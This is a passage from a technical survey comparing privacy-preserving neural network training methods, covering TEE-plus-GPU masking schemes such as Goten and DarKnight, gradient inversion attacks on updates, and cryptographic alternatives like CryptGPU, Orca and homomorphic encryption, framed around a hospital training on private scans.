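### Timings from two sets of machines

Ng and colleagues estimated these speeds by combining timings from two setups, and never ran the complete system with SGX's hardware protection. They rented three Google Cloud machines with V100 GPUs, but the processors in them did not support that protection, so they ran Goten there in SGX's simulation mode, which skips it, to time the GPUs and the network. They then timed the enclave's work (masking, unmasking, data transfers and non-linear layers) on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-7700 processor and working SGX.

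Ng and colleagues ran each part at least five times, and the times varied by less than 10%, so the individual measurements look sound. The combined figure leaves out anything that happens only when the parts run together, such as one enclave waiting for the other. The training times are even less direct, because they come from accuracy curves that Ng and colleagues recorded for both versions on a GPU and then rescaled in time to match the table.

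The published code for *GPU-Outsourcing Trusted Execution of Neural Network Training* could not protect a hospital's scans either. On its page, Ng, Chow and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept for performance tests only and warn that it is "full of security vulnerabilities". It does not set up a secure connection to the client or produce an attestation the client could verify.

Ng and colleagues also estimated Goten's speed on other networks. The cloud machines had links of 8 gigabits per second with delays below 5 milliseconds. The estimates replaced the measured communication time with times calculated for different bandwidths and a delay of 20 milliseconds. By these estimates, Goten needed at least 100 megabits per second between the servers to beat CaffeScone, and the gain levelled off at about 8 times near 10 gigabits per second.

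### Training without server C

The enclaves can replace server C by preparing u, v and z themselves before training starts. Ng and colleagues estimate that this preparation would run 1.03 times as fast as training, so it would roughly halve the overall throughput. Goten would then be about 3.4 times as fast as CaffeScone.

The estimate assumes two copies of CaffeScone's linear layers on each of the two servers. One copy handles about 50,000 images an hour, so all four would have to run at full speed to come close to Goten's 196,733, even though the two on each processor would have to share its 90 MB of protected memory. The objection that Ng and colleagues raise against Slalom also applies to Goten with two servers, because the enclaves again do the full multiplication themselves. Goten still has one advantage over Slalom, because its stored products remain valid when the weights change.

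### Servers that must not collude

In the example, server A's owner holds the weight share 60 and server B's owner holds 44. If they add their shares, they get 104, which is 3 modulo 101, the secret weight. Server C's owner can recover the weight with either of them, since e + u = 84 + 20 is also 104. Any two of the three owners can together recover all the weights and inputs.

In *SoK*, a survey of cryptographic methods for neural networks, Ng and Chow note that three-server systems make a stronger assumption than two-server systems, because a dishonest server has two possible accomplices instead of one. Removing server C therefore improves security, but it halves the speed.

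A hospital that rents all three machines from the same cloud provider gets no protection from the shares, because the provider has all of them. Running one server itself would not be enough, since the other two could still combine their shares. Ng and colleagues suggest choosing the server operators from competing cloud providers, public bodies such as a monetary authority, or the organisations that contribute data. For example, three of the hospitals training a joint model could each run one server. But independent organisations are less likely to have their machines in the same building, and Goten needs fast links between the servers.

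Niu, Ali and Avestimehr (2021), in *3LegRace*, object that both Goten and DarKnight lose their privacy if the servers collude. Their alternative needs only one TEE and ordinary GPUs. The TEE keeps the most informative part of each input and sends the rest to the GPU with a little noise added. They report training up to 7.6 times faster than in a TEE alone, close to Goten's gain. However, the noise only limits how much information about the data leaks to the GPU, and the method does not hide the weights.

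The non-collusion assumption covers only the data visible on the GPUs. Each enclave holds the complete training data, the weights and the seeds, so an attacker who breaks into one enclave does not need to collude with anyone. Even a small leak, such as the seed for u, would be enough. If server A's owner learned that seed through a side channel, they could add u to the e on their own GPU to get the weights. As a precaution, Ng and colleagues compiled the enclave's code with -march=native, a setting meant to avoid branches that depend on the data. It lets the compiler use all of the processor's instructions, some of which can replace a branch, but data-dependent branches may remain, and the setting does not hide which memory addresses the program reads.

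## DarKnight: training on mixtures of masked inputs

DarKnight, which Hashemi and colleagues presented at the MICRO computer-architecture conference in 2021, trains with one enclave and several GPUs. Unlike Goten, it leaves the weights visible, which makes the masking much simpler. Slalom's masks fail in training because the TEE would have to multiply every mask by weights that keep changing. In DarKnight, the GPUs do that multiplication too, because the mask is mixed into the data they process.

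### Mixing and unmixing

The TEE takes K images at a time and draws one array of random noise the size of an image. It then computes K + 1 mixtures, each a weighted sum of all K images and the noise. The coefficients in these sums are random, and the TEE redraws them for each batch and keeps them secret. Each GPU receives one mixture, multiplies it by the layer's weights and returns the result.

Take two inputs, 4 and 7, noise of 50 and a weight of 3, all modulo 101.

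| GPU | Coefficients for 4, 7 and 50 | Mixture it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 + 14 + 50 = 68 | 3 × 68 = 204, which is 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 + 7 + 100 = 111, which is 10 | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 8 + 7 + 50 = 65 | 3 × 65 = 195, which is 94 |

Because the layer is linear, the returned numbers are the same mixtures of the results the TEE wants. Let a and b be the weight's products with the two inputs, and c its product with the noise. Then a + 2b + c = 2, a + b + 2c = 30 and 2a + b + c = 94. The TEE knows the coefficients, so it can solve for all three unknowns:

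- a = (3 × 94 − 2 − 30) / 4 = 250 / 4. Modulo 101, 250 is 48, so a = 12.
- b = (3 × 2 − 30 − 94) / 4 = −118 / 4. Modulo 101, −118 is 84, so b = 21.

These are 3 × 4 and 3 × 7. The noise product c comes out as 49, and the TEE throws it away.

GPU 1's operator sees only 68, and the noise hides the two inputs as a one-time pad does. GPU 2's mixture contains the noise twice, but the inputs are still hidden because doubling a uniformly random number modulo a prime gives another uniformly random number.

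The TEE uses the same nine coefficients for every pixel, so it solves the system once per group of images and then only multiplies and adds. In the VGG16 layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, mixing and unmixing a pair of images takes about 31,000 multiplications per image, while the layer itself takes 16.8 million. The GPUs do 1/K more work than without masking, since they also process the noise. A larger K reduces this overhead, but the TEE has to hold all K images at once. In the first version of the paper, a 2020 preprint, Hashemi and colleagues put the practical limit at four to eight images on SGX with 128 MB of protected memory.

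### The backward pass

Training also needs the gradient for each layer's weights. For one image, this is the product of the layer's input and an error signal, which measures how much a change in each of the layer's outputs would change the loss. The error signals differ from image to image, so the TEE cannot unmix the gradients the way it unmixes the forward pass.

The TEE does not have to recover each input's gradient, because a weight update needs only the sum of the gradients over the batch. It can choose coefficients that let it get this sum directly. The GPUs keep their mixtures from the forward pass. Each GPU also combines the K error signals using a second set of coefficients, multiplies the combination by its mixture, and returns the product. The TEE then scales each product by a coefficient from a third set and adds the results to get the sum of the gradients.

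Suppose the error signals in the example are 2 for the first input and 5 for the second. The correct sum is 2 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 43.

| GPU | Combined error signal | Times its mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 + 3 × 5 = 13 | 13 × 68 = 884, which is 76 |
| 2 | −2 − 5 = −7 | −7 × 10 = −70, which is 31 |
| 3 | 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 | 1 × 65 = 65 |

The three products add up to 172. Here the scaling coefficient is one quarter for all three GPUs, so the result is 172 / 4 = 43. The noise cancels because its total coefficient is 13 × 1 − 7 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 0. The TEE gets 43 without receiving the separate gradients, 8 and 35.

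In general, let A be the matrix of mixing coefficients, B the matrix of error-signal coefficients and Γ the diagonal matrix of scaling coefficients. The TEE chooses them so that BᵀΓA has ones in the entries that pair an image with its own error signal and zeros everywhere else, including the entire noise column.

The backward pass also multiplies the error signals by the weights to get the signals for the previous layer. The GPUs can do this without masking, since DarKnight hides neither the error signals nor the weights.

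### Colluding GPUs and false results

If the operators of GPUs 1 and 3 subtract 65 from 68, the noise cancels and leaves 3, the difference between the two patients' values (7 − 4). To prevent this, the TEE can mix in M separate noise arrays instead of one and make K + M mixtures. Any M GPUs then hold M mixtures covered by M independent random arrays, so their operators together learn nothing about the inputs, though the operators of M + 1 GPUs can cancel the noise.

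One more GPU lets the TEE check the results. To mix K images and withstand M colluding GPUs, DarKnight therefore needs K′ ≥ K + M + 1 GPUs. With eight GPUs, it can mix six images if no two GPUs collude, but only four if it has to withstand three colluding GPUs. With three GPUs, it cannot mix two images and also check the results.

The extra GPU receives another mixture of the same inputs and noise. With coefficients (1, 1, 1), it would get 4 + 7 + 50 = 61 and return 3 × 61 = 183, which is 82 modulo 101. The TEE solves for 12, 21 and 49 from the first three answers, and these also add up to 82. If GPU 2 had returned 31 instead of 30, the TEE would have solved for 37, 46 and 75, which add up to 57 modulo 101, and it would have detected the mismatch.

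This check compares the GPUs' answers only with one another. If all four GPUs used a weight of 4 instead of 3, their answers would be 70, 40, 58 and 42. The TEE would solve for 16, 28 and 99, which add up to 42, and accept the wrong results. Slalom's check avoids this weakness because the TEE uses the real weights in it. DarKnight's check works only if at least one GPU is honest.

Both guarantees are therefore weak when one party controls all the GPUs. Xu and Fang (2024) note in their paper on *Tempo*, a later training system, that DarKnight supports multiple GPUs only on the same server. Goten's three servers, by contrast, could belong to different organisations. A hospital that rents a DarKnight server gets all its GPUs from a single provider, which can copy everything they receive. Hashemi and colleagues' bound still protects the hospital from an attacker who has broken into M of the GPUs,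 but not from the provider.

The 2020 preprint made no assumption about collusion. It used floating-point numbers and sent all K + 1 mixtures to one GPU, with noise chosen so that a one-megapixel image would leak at most one bit. But that GPU held as many mixtures as there were unknowns, so anyone who learned the coefficients could undo the mixing the same way the TEE does.

### Measured speed

Hashemi and colleagues compared DarKnight with running the same training entirely inside SGX. The second column repeats the speed of three unprotected GPUs for reference.

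| Network | Three unprotected GPUs | DarKnight, without pipelining |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 273× | over 8× |
| ResNet50 | 217× | 4.2× |
| MobileNetV2 | 80× | 2.2× |

Pipelining lets the TEE work on one group of images while the GPUs work on another. Hashemi and colleagues report an average speed-up of 6.5 times, which must include pipelining because the three figures in the table average only about 4.8. Three unprotected GPUs were still 24 to 41 times faster than DarKnight. That range must also refer to the pipelined version, because without pipelining the gap for ResNet50 would be 52 times.

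DarKnight's speed-ups are too large to come only from moving the linear layers out of the enclave. For VGG16, linear layers took 84% of the SGX-only training time, leaving 16% for everything else, but DarKnight finished in less than 12.5%, including the mixing and the transfers. For ResNet50, the non-linear steps took 39% of the SGX-only time, and DarKnight needed only 24% in total. The non-linear steps must therefore have run at least 1.6 times faster, although they were still in the enclave. This is probably because the enclave pages less once the weights and the linear work are outside. As with Goten, that part of the gain should mostly disappear on newer SGX processors.

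MobileNetV2 gains least, as MobileNet did with Slalom, because its layers leave the GPUs little to take over.

*Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021), the workshop version of the paper, reports the same speeds for floating-point arithmetic as the conference paper, but gives the middle network as ResNet152, not ResNet50. Either the move to a finite field barely slowed training or the conference paper kept the earlier timings, and the ResNet row is uncertain in both cases. Xu and Fang also ran DarKnight when they evaluated Tempo. Training ResNet50 on the small CIFAR-10 images took 11.9 hours with DarKnight, 67.3 hours in the TEE alone and 22 minutes on an unprotected GPU. DarKnight was 5.7 times faster than the TEE and 33 times slower than the GPU, both in line with the original results. However, they used SGX's simulation mode, which leaves out the hardware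 protection.

### What the GPUs can still see

DarKnight masks only the inputs of each layer. The GPUs have access to the weights, the error signals of each image and the summed update, which the provider can work out from the change in the weights.

The error signals alone reveal the diagnoses. With the usual loss function for classifiers, the error signal at the last layer is the network's predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so only the true class has a negative entry. If a two-class cancer detector produces (0.3, −0.3) for a scan, the scan belongs to the second class. A provider that offloads the last layer like any other would learn the label of every training image without seeing the image.

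They also show which parts of the network responded to each image. In the backward pass, ReLU sets the error signal to zero wherever its output was zero. VGG16 has a ReLU directly after almost every linear layer, so the zeros reveal to the GPUs which units were active. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* describes a similar leak in another system, which hid real rows of data among decoys before sending them to an untrusted machine. The training loss ignored the decoys, so their gradients were exactly zero. In each of nine runs, the pattern of zeros identified the real rows in all 4,096 mixed batches.

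An attacker can learn more about the inputs from error signals and updates together than from either alone. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) builds on the fact that the summed update of a fully connected layer is a linear combination of the layer's inputs. The coefficients are the error signals, which attackers usually do not know but DarKnight's GPUs have.

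Suppose a layer has two outputs, and two scans have the values 4 and 7 at one input position. If the error signals are (2, 1) for the first scan and (5, 3) for the second, the updates for that position are 2 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 43 and 1 × 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Anyone who knows the error signals and the updates can solve these two equations for the two inputs. VGG16's first fully connected layer has 4,096 outputs, so a batch of 128 images gives 4,096 equations for each input position and only 128 unknowns. Averaging over the batch would not hide the individual inputs as long as the error signals are linearly independent.

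This is a deduction from what the GPUs receive, not a measured attack. It gives only the inputs of that layer, which are features the convolutions have extracted from the scan, not the scan itself. It also does not apply to the early convolutions, which reuse a few weights across the whole image. The update of VGG16's first layer has 1,728 weight entries, while a single image has 150,528 values. Still, the network bases its diagnosis on these features, and the masks were supposed to hide them.

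### Recovering data from updates

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that updates can leak data but argue that large batches reduce the leak, because each update mixes many images. Researchers studying gradient inversion have tested this claim, mostly for federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train a shared model by sending a server their updates instead of their data. The server receives roughly the same information as DarKnight's GPUs, except for the individual error signals.

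Early results supported the reply. Niu and colleagues note that the original 2019 attack by Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed single images well but not large batches. The attack starts from random images and adjusts them until they produce the same update. When Niu and colleagues tried a version of it against their own system with batches of 64, it matched the updates closely but did not produce recognisable images.

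Newer attacks of this kind also weaken as batch size grows, but more slowly. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) improves several of these attacks for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. At a batch size of 4, the improvement raised one attack's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely the recovered pixels match the originals, from 12.1 to 21.0 decibels. The gains were smaller but still measurable at batch sizes of 16 and 32. For text, *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) found that recovery from the language model BERT got worse at batches of 64 to 128 sentences, but the attack still recovered a substantial amount of the private text.

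A second kind of attack computes the data exactly instead of searching for them, and large batches offer much less protection against it. If only one image in the batch activates a given ReLU unit in the first layer, that image alone determines the unit's update. The update for the unit's weights is the image times some number c, and the update for its bias (a constant added to its output) is c, so dividing the weight update by the bias update gives the image.

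In large batches, few units respond to only one image, so earlier attacks of this type recovered only part of the batch. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) describe an attacker who subtracts each recovered image's contribution from the update. This leaves other units with only one remaining image, which the attacker can then recover. The method borrows from an error-correcting code in which a receiver rebuilds a file one piece at a time. An attacker who only observed honest training recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with their labels. The best earlier passive attack recovered at most about 65 images on a network of the same width.

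The attack works only if the network's first layer is fully connected and followed by ReLU. VGG16, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 all start with convolutions, so the attack does not apply directly to the networks Hashemi and colleagues tested. It would apply to a simple network that a hospital trains on laboratory values, since such networks often start with a fully connected layer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 such tabular records.

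A similar subtraction step works for text. According to *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), the strongest earlier method failed once the number of tokens in a batch reached about the length of the model's internal vectors. Removing the sentences already recovered allowed the recovery of others they had obscured.

Batch size therefore limits leakage for some networks and hardly at all for others, and the limit has kept changing. DarKnight's proof covers only the masked inputs, so it doesn't protect the update. The hospital would need to hide the weights, as Ng and colleagues do in Goten, or add noise to the updates inside the TEE before the GPUs receive the new weights.

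### Training systems after DarKnight

Later systems have mostly dropped DarKnight's one-time-pad masks, each for a different benefit. The table gives their speed relative to running everything in the TEE and relative to an unprotected GPU. The hardware, networks and tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it protects | Faster than TEE alone | Slower than plain GPU |
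|---|---|---|---|
| DarKnight, Hashemi and colleagues | Inputs, if at most M GPUs collude | 6.5× on average | 24–41× |
| AsymML, Niu and colleagues | Inputs, up to a limited leak | 5.8–7.6× | about 15× |
| Tempo, Xu and Fang | Inputs and weights, by scaling and shuffling | 3.1–4.9× | 25–55× |
| *Towards TEE-Certified DP* | Correct training only | about 7–9× | 1.04–1.15× |

AsymML, the system Niu and colleagues describe in *3LegRace*, avoids DarKnight's collusion assumption by keeping the most informative part of each input in the TEE. The channels of a layer's input (its separate feature maps) are highly correlated, so a few combined channels carry most of the information. The TEE computes these with an approximate singular value decomposition and runs the convolution on them. The GPU runs the same convolution on the noised remainder, and because convolution is linear, the TEE only has to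 add the two results.

The remainder is small, so it needs little noise. On CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, whereas the same privacy level would have required 2.5 if they had added noise to the whole input. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training, while noise on the whole input reduced it sharply.

The privacy guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change what an observer sees. Niu and colleagues set the limit, called ε, to 1. However, their noise formula includes neither the number of layers nor the number of training steps, so it appears to cover only a single transfer to the GPU. Leaks of this kind add up over the 100 to 200 passes that training makes through the data. Their attack tests are reassuring but used only one attack of each type, on small images. The GPU also sees the error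 signals, as in DarKnight.

Most of AsymML's remaining slowdown came from moving data between the processor and the GPU. The transfers were particularly slow in the backward pass through the first few convolutions, where the data are largest.

Tempo hides the weights as well as the inputs. The TEE multiplies the rows and columns of both tables by secret factors and shuffles them so that the changes cancel in the product. In the earlier layer, the weights (3, 5) and input (4, 7) give a correct output of 47. The TEE could swap the two positions, divide the weight 5 by 5, multiply the input 7 by 5, and then double both weights. The GPU receives weights (2, 6) and inputs (35, 4) and returns 2 × 35 + 6 × 4 = 94. The TEE halves this to get 47.

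This works on ordinary decimals, so Tempo does not lose accuracy to quantisation. Its ResNet50 reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as did the unmasked version. Tempo also halves the masking work by reusing the forward pass's masked tables in the backward pass. The TEE checks the results with Freivalds' method, as in Slalom. Xu and Fang call Tempo the first system to protect both the inputs and the weights in distributed cloud training, but Goten had already hidden both in 2021.

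The protection is weaker than a one-time pad. For example, a zero stays a zero after scaling, so the GPU can count the zeros in an input or a weight table. Xu and Fang's privacy proof shows that there are too many possible keys to try them all, but it does not rule out cleverer attacks. *TEESlice* (2024), which surveys ways of splitting a network between a TEE and a GPU, likewise describes shuffling as taking little computation but being only weakly confidential, and warns that attackers may crack it. The TEE can also keep the same key for every batch in a pass through the data, which gives an observer many examples to compare.

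Two systems from 2026 that pair a processor's TEE with unprotected GPUs do not hide the data. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the company that trains the model owns the GPUs and may see the data, but it has a motive to skip the noise it promised its regulator, because noise makes the model worse. The overhead is small because the TEE rechecks only a random sample of the GPU's work. A cheating company could falsify up to about 50 training steps with little chance of detection, but in the experiments this gained it little or no accuracy.

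*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same idea to customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The GPUs run at full speed and record cryptographic commitments to their results, so the provider cannot change the results later. The customer can then have a TEE recompute selected blocks, each covering a few layers and training steps. Neither system would keep the hospital's scans from its provider, since the GPUs work on readable data.

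## The cost compared with cryptographic protocols

Cryptographic protocols can train a network on hidden data without a TEE, so the hospital would not have to trust a chip. They are slower than masked offloading, but how much slower depends on what the comparison includes. In 2021, Goten was 132 times as fast as Falcon, then the fastest cryptographic system for training on CIFAR-10. By 2024, a cryptographic system on GPUs processed almost as many images an hour as Goten, though its figure left out much of the work.

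### Computing on shares and ciphertexts

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) uses shares like those that Goten's enclaves send to their GPUs. The hospital gives each server one share of every pixel. The servers can add shares without communicating, and they multiply them with Beaver's method. Goten's enclaves know the complete values, but no MPC server may, so the servers also have to compute ReLU on shares.

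ReLU is difficult to compute on secret shares because a single share reveals nothing about the sign of the number. Modulo 101, for example, the shares 60 and 44 stand for 3, which ReLU keeps, while 60 and 38 stand for −3, which ReLU replaces with zero. The server that holds 60 cannot tell the two cases apart. Protocols usually convert the shares into shares of the individual bits and run a comparison circuit on those, which takes several rounds of messages. Max pooling needs several comparisons for each window.

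Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, report that one ReLU takes 8.3 KB of traffic with garbled circuits, an older technique for such comparisons. Almost all of the 13.6 million outputs of VGG16's linear layers go through a ReLU, so a single image would need about 113 GB, roughly 2,000 times as much as in Slalom.

A newer technique, function secret sharing, cuts this to 18 bytes per ReLU. It uses the same kind of mask as Slalom. In the earlier example, an input of −3 with a mask of 5 became 2, and applying ReLU to 2 did not lead to the right result. With function secret sharing, a trusted dealer who knows the mask splits the function "subtract 5, then apply ReLU" into two keys, neither of which reveals the 5. Each server applies its key to the 2, and their results add up to the correct answer, 0. The keys are large and the servers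 can use each one only once, so the technique moves most of the traffic to an offline phase.

Fully homomorphic encryption needs no second server. The hospital encrypts its data, and the provider computes on the ciphertexts without the key. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) explain in *Beyond Latency* that most such systems use a scheme that supports only addition and multiplication, so the systems have to replace ReLU with polynomials. Every operation also adds noise to the ciphertext, and the provider regularly has to run a compute-intensive refresh, called bootstrapping, to remove it. A ciphertext can be thousands of times larger than the number it encodes. For ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues estimate that the largest layer alone would need 228 GB of GPU memory.

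Training adds transposed matrices, weight updates and many more ciphertext refreshes (bootstrapping). *CryptoTrain* (2024) avoids bootstrapping by having the client take part, and *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a client that runs the training itself and sends only the heaviest computations to a server. The client then does roughly what the TEE does in masked offloading. This arrangement is less useful to a hospital that rents machines because it has too little hardware.

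### The comparisons in the Slalom and Goten papers

Tramèr and Boneh compared running a network inside the enclave with two cryptographic systems for inference. SafetyNets reached at most 1/200 of the enclave's throughput and Gazelle at most 1/1000. With masking, Slalom was at least four times faster than the enclave alone, so it would be at least 4,000 times faster than Gazelle.

However, the systems offer different protections. SafetyNets proves to the client that the answer is correct but does not hide the input. Gazelle hides the input from the server and the model from the client but does not check the result. The enclave offers all three protections if the client trusts Intel. Tramèr and Boneh note that their comparison spans different trust models.

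Goten and Falcon are more alike, since both train on CIFAR-10 with three servers that must not collude. Goten processed 196,733 images an hour training VGG-11, and Falcon processed 1,482 training the larger VGG-16. Ng and colleagues estimate that VGG-16 needs at most twice the computation, so on equal networks Goten would still be at least 66 times as fast. Falcon also ran on CPUs, without GPUs or TEEs.

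Falcon's speed is uncertain too. Tan, Knott and colleagues (2021), in *CryptGPU*, reran its published code and needed 361 seconds for a batch of 32 images, or about 320 images an hour, even though the run left out the gradients of the last layer. By this figure, Goten would be over 600 times faster.

CryptGPU is a better comparison because it is an MPC system that runs entirely on GPUs. Tan and colleagues tested it on three servers with one Nvidia V100 each, the same GPU that Ng and colleagues used. Network speeds were also similar, at about 10 gigabits per second for CryptGPU and 8 for Goten. CryptGPU trained VGG-16 on a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images in 12.14 seconds, or about 9,500 images an hour. Goten was about 21 times faster, or at least 10 times after allowing for its smaller neural network. A large part of the 132-fold lead therefore came from the GPUs.

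The linear layers took 6.3 of CryptGPU's 12.1 seconds, and ReLU took 4.7. GPUs are not built for exact arithmetic on 64-bit integers, so CryptGPU splits each number into smaller pieces and multiplies those separately. Tan and colleagues found private training roughly 2,000 times slower than ordinary training on a GPU. DarKnight's slowdown was far smaller, at 24 to 41 times, but it was measured on other networks and hardware.

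### Cryptographic training on GPUs since 2021

*Piranha*, a GPU platform for MPC from 2022, cut the training time of three existing protocols by a factor of 16 to 48 compared with their CPU versions. *Orca* (Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) combined GPUs with function secret sharing. It trained a VGG-16 on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images in 2.49 seconds, while Piranha took 18.1 seconds on the same machines. The table converts the published times to images per hour.

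| System | Network | Set-up | CIFAR-10 images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, from Ng and colleagues | VGG-16 | Three servers, no GPU | 1,482 |
| CryptGPU, Tan and colleagues | VGG-16 | Three servers, one V100 each | about 9,500 |
| Piranha, from Jawalkar and colleagues | VGG-16 | Two servers and a dealer, one A6000 each | about 25,500 |
| Orca, Jawalkar and colleagues | VGG-16 | Two servers and a dealer, one A6000 each | about 185,000 |
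| CaffeScone, from Ng and colleagues | VGG-11 | One desktop processor with SGX | 28,800 |
| Goten, Ng and colleagues | VGG-11 | Three servers, one V100 each, two enclaves | 196,733 |

Orca reached 94% of Goten's speed on a larger network and without a TEE. The comparison favours Orca in several ways, though, so the actual gap may be larger.

Orca's time covers only the online phase, including reading the keys from disk, and leaves out the dealer's work. Jawalkar and colleagues write that almost all of the offline time goes into moving the keys from the dealer to the servers. They do not give the key size for VGG-16, but for CNN3, a much smaller network with 200,000 parameters, each server needs 11.5 GB of keys for every batch of 100 images. Sending them over a link as fast as the one between the two servers would take about 10 seconds, while the online phase takes 2.4 seconds. If the keys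 had to arrive during training, CNN3 would take about five times as long to train. Keys for one pass through CIFAR-10 would fill almost 6 TB on each server. Slalom's offline phase raises the same problem, but Goten's figure already includes the random numbers that server C prepares.

Piranha's VGG-16 run also reached only 55% test accuracy, compared with 67% for the same network in ordinary training and 89% for Goten. At its measured speed, the run was long enough for only about ten passes through the data, against up to 200 for Goten, so the short schedule probably explains much of the difference. Piranha's run used two shortcuts, which Orca adopted to match it. They replace the exponential function in the last layer with straight lines and let each server round its own shares, and Jawalkar and colleagues call the second insecure. Without the shortcuts, Orca trained CNN3 to 69% in 112 minutes.

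Finally, Orca needs a fast network. On a 293 Mbit/s link with a 60 ms delay, its VGG-16 batch took 38.4 seconds, or 12,000 images an hour. A single desktop enclave running VGG-11 in CaffeScone was more than twice as fast and did not need a network. Even if VGG-16 takes twice as much computation as VGG-11, the enclave would still be slightly faster.

Jawalkar and colleagues estimate that training on ImageNet, which has larger images, would take years even with Orca, and *PIGEON* (2025) still describes private training of VGG-16 or ResNet-50 on ImageNet as infeasible. *PIGEON* also reports that in MPC, GPUs speed up the linear layers but are counterproductive for ReLU. Masked offloading likewise uses the GPU only for linear layers, though for a different reason.

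### Figures from 2026

The most demanding recent result is *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for the language model RoBERTa-large entirely in MPC. The model learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative from only 32 example sentences and reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training.

Each training step required 25.9 GB of traffic per server, or 3.9 TB over the whole run of 150 steps. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, accounted for 15.3 GB of each step's traffic, and the linear layers for only 0.7 GB. On an ordinary processor, by contrast, the linear layers take almost all of the time.

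Xie and colleagues accepted this overhead because protocols with less overhead leak information. Earlier systems for private fine-tuning reveal intermediate results to the data's owner at every step. Xie and colleagues used the results from a single batch of 32 sentences to build a copy of the adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Some of the high speeds reported for MPC therefore come from protocols with weaker privacy. Piranha, for instance, reveals intermediate values in the last layer, according to Jawalkar and colleagues.

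Two smaller results are closer to the hospital's situation. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes three servers that train a network to find rare cells linked to disease. The hospitals only need to supply shares of their data and can then go offline. Cutting the bandwidth from 5 gigabits per second to 1 more than doubled the training time. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a network under homomorphic encryption on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for the same training on unencrypted data. Training was 49 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU.

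For inference, Huang and colleagues ran homomorphic encryption and two types of MPC on the same hardware. The MPC times below are for the faster type and include the offline phase.

| Work | Task | Parties | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on 32 sentences | Two and a dealer | 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 2.5 hours |
| Xie and colleagues | The same | Two and a dealer | 200 Mbps, 40 ms | 27.7 hours |
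| *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* | Training a cell classifier, 20 passes | Three | 5 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 20 minutes |
| Mihara | Training on 4,800 MNIST images, 10 passes | One server, homomorphic encryption | Not used during training | 49 minutes |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-50 on one image | Two | 8 Gbps, 0.02 ms | 2.5 seconds |
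| Huang and colleagues | The same | Two | 8 Gbps, 70 ms | 29 seconds |
| Huang and colleagues | The same | One server, homomorphic encryption | Hardly matters | 164 seconds (estimate) |

According to *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025), homomorphic encryption needs 1,000 to 10,000 or more times as much computation as MPC. The measured times are much closer because MPC servers spend much of their time waiting for each other. In the table, homomorphic encryption is 66 times slower than MPC on a local network but only about six times slower over a long distance. For ResNet-20, a much smaller model, it was faster than MPC over long distances, taking 1.7 seconds compared with about 7.

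Huang and colleagues treat the long-distance network as the realistic one because, as with Goten, independent operators are unlikely to share a building.

The gap between masked offloading and cryptography has therefore narrowed a great deal for small images, fast networks and work that a dealer can prepare in advance. It is probably still large for ImageNet-sized training and for servers that are far apart. More precise figures would need a test of both methods on the same network, data and hardware, and nobody appears to have published one. Huang and colleagues left out TEEs, as did *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser, 2026). Jawalkar and colleagues mention TEEs only as related work, and Xie and colleagues compared VeilTune only with other cryptographic systems.

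### What each approach trusts

A slower method may be the better choice if the hospital finds its assumptions easier to accept. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends TEEs when users are willing to trust the hardware, because existing software needs fewer changes. All of these systems rely on ordinary encryption or random number generators, so the last column includes only assumptions beyond those.

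| Approach | Chip maker | Parties that do not collude | Further mathematical assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network in a TEE | Yes | No | No |
| Slalom | Yes | No | No |
| DarKnight | Yes | Yes, among the GPUs | No |
| Goten | Yes | Yes, three servers | No |
| Falcon, CryptGPU | No | Yes, three servers | No |
| Orca, VeilTune | No | Yes, two servers and a dealer | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | No | Yes |

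Goten is faster than CryptGPU, but it needs two of the three kinds of trust, and its privacy fails if either is misplaced. CryptGPU is exposed only to collusion.

The MPC systems CryptGPU, Orca and VeilTune all assume that the servers follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they see. Slalom's correctness check does not need this assumption, but it relies on the TEE.

### Using a TEE to speed up MPC

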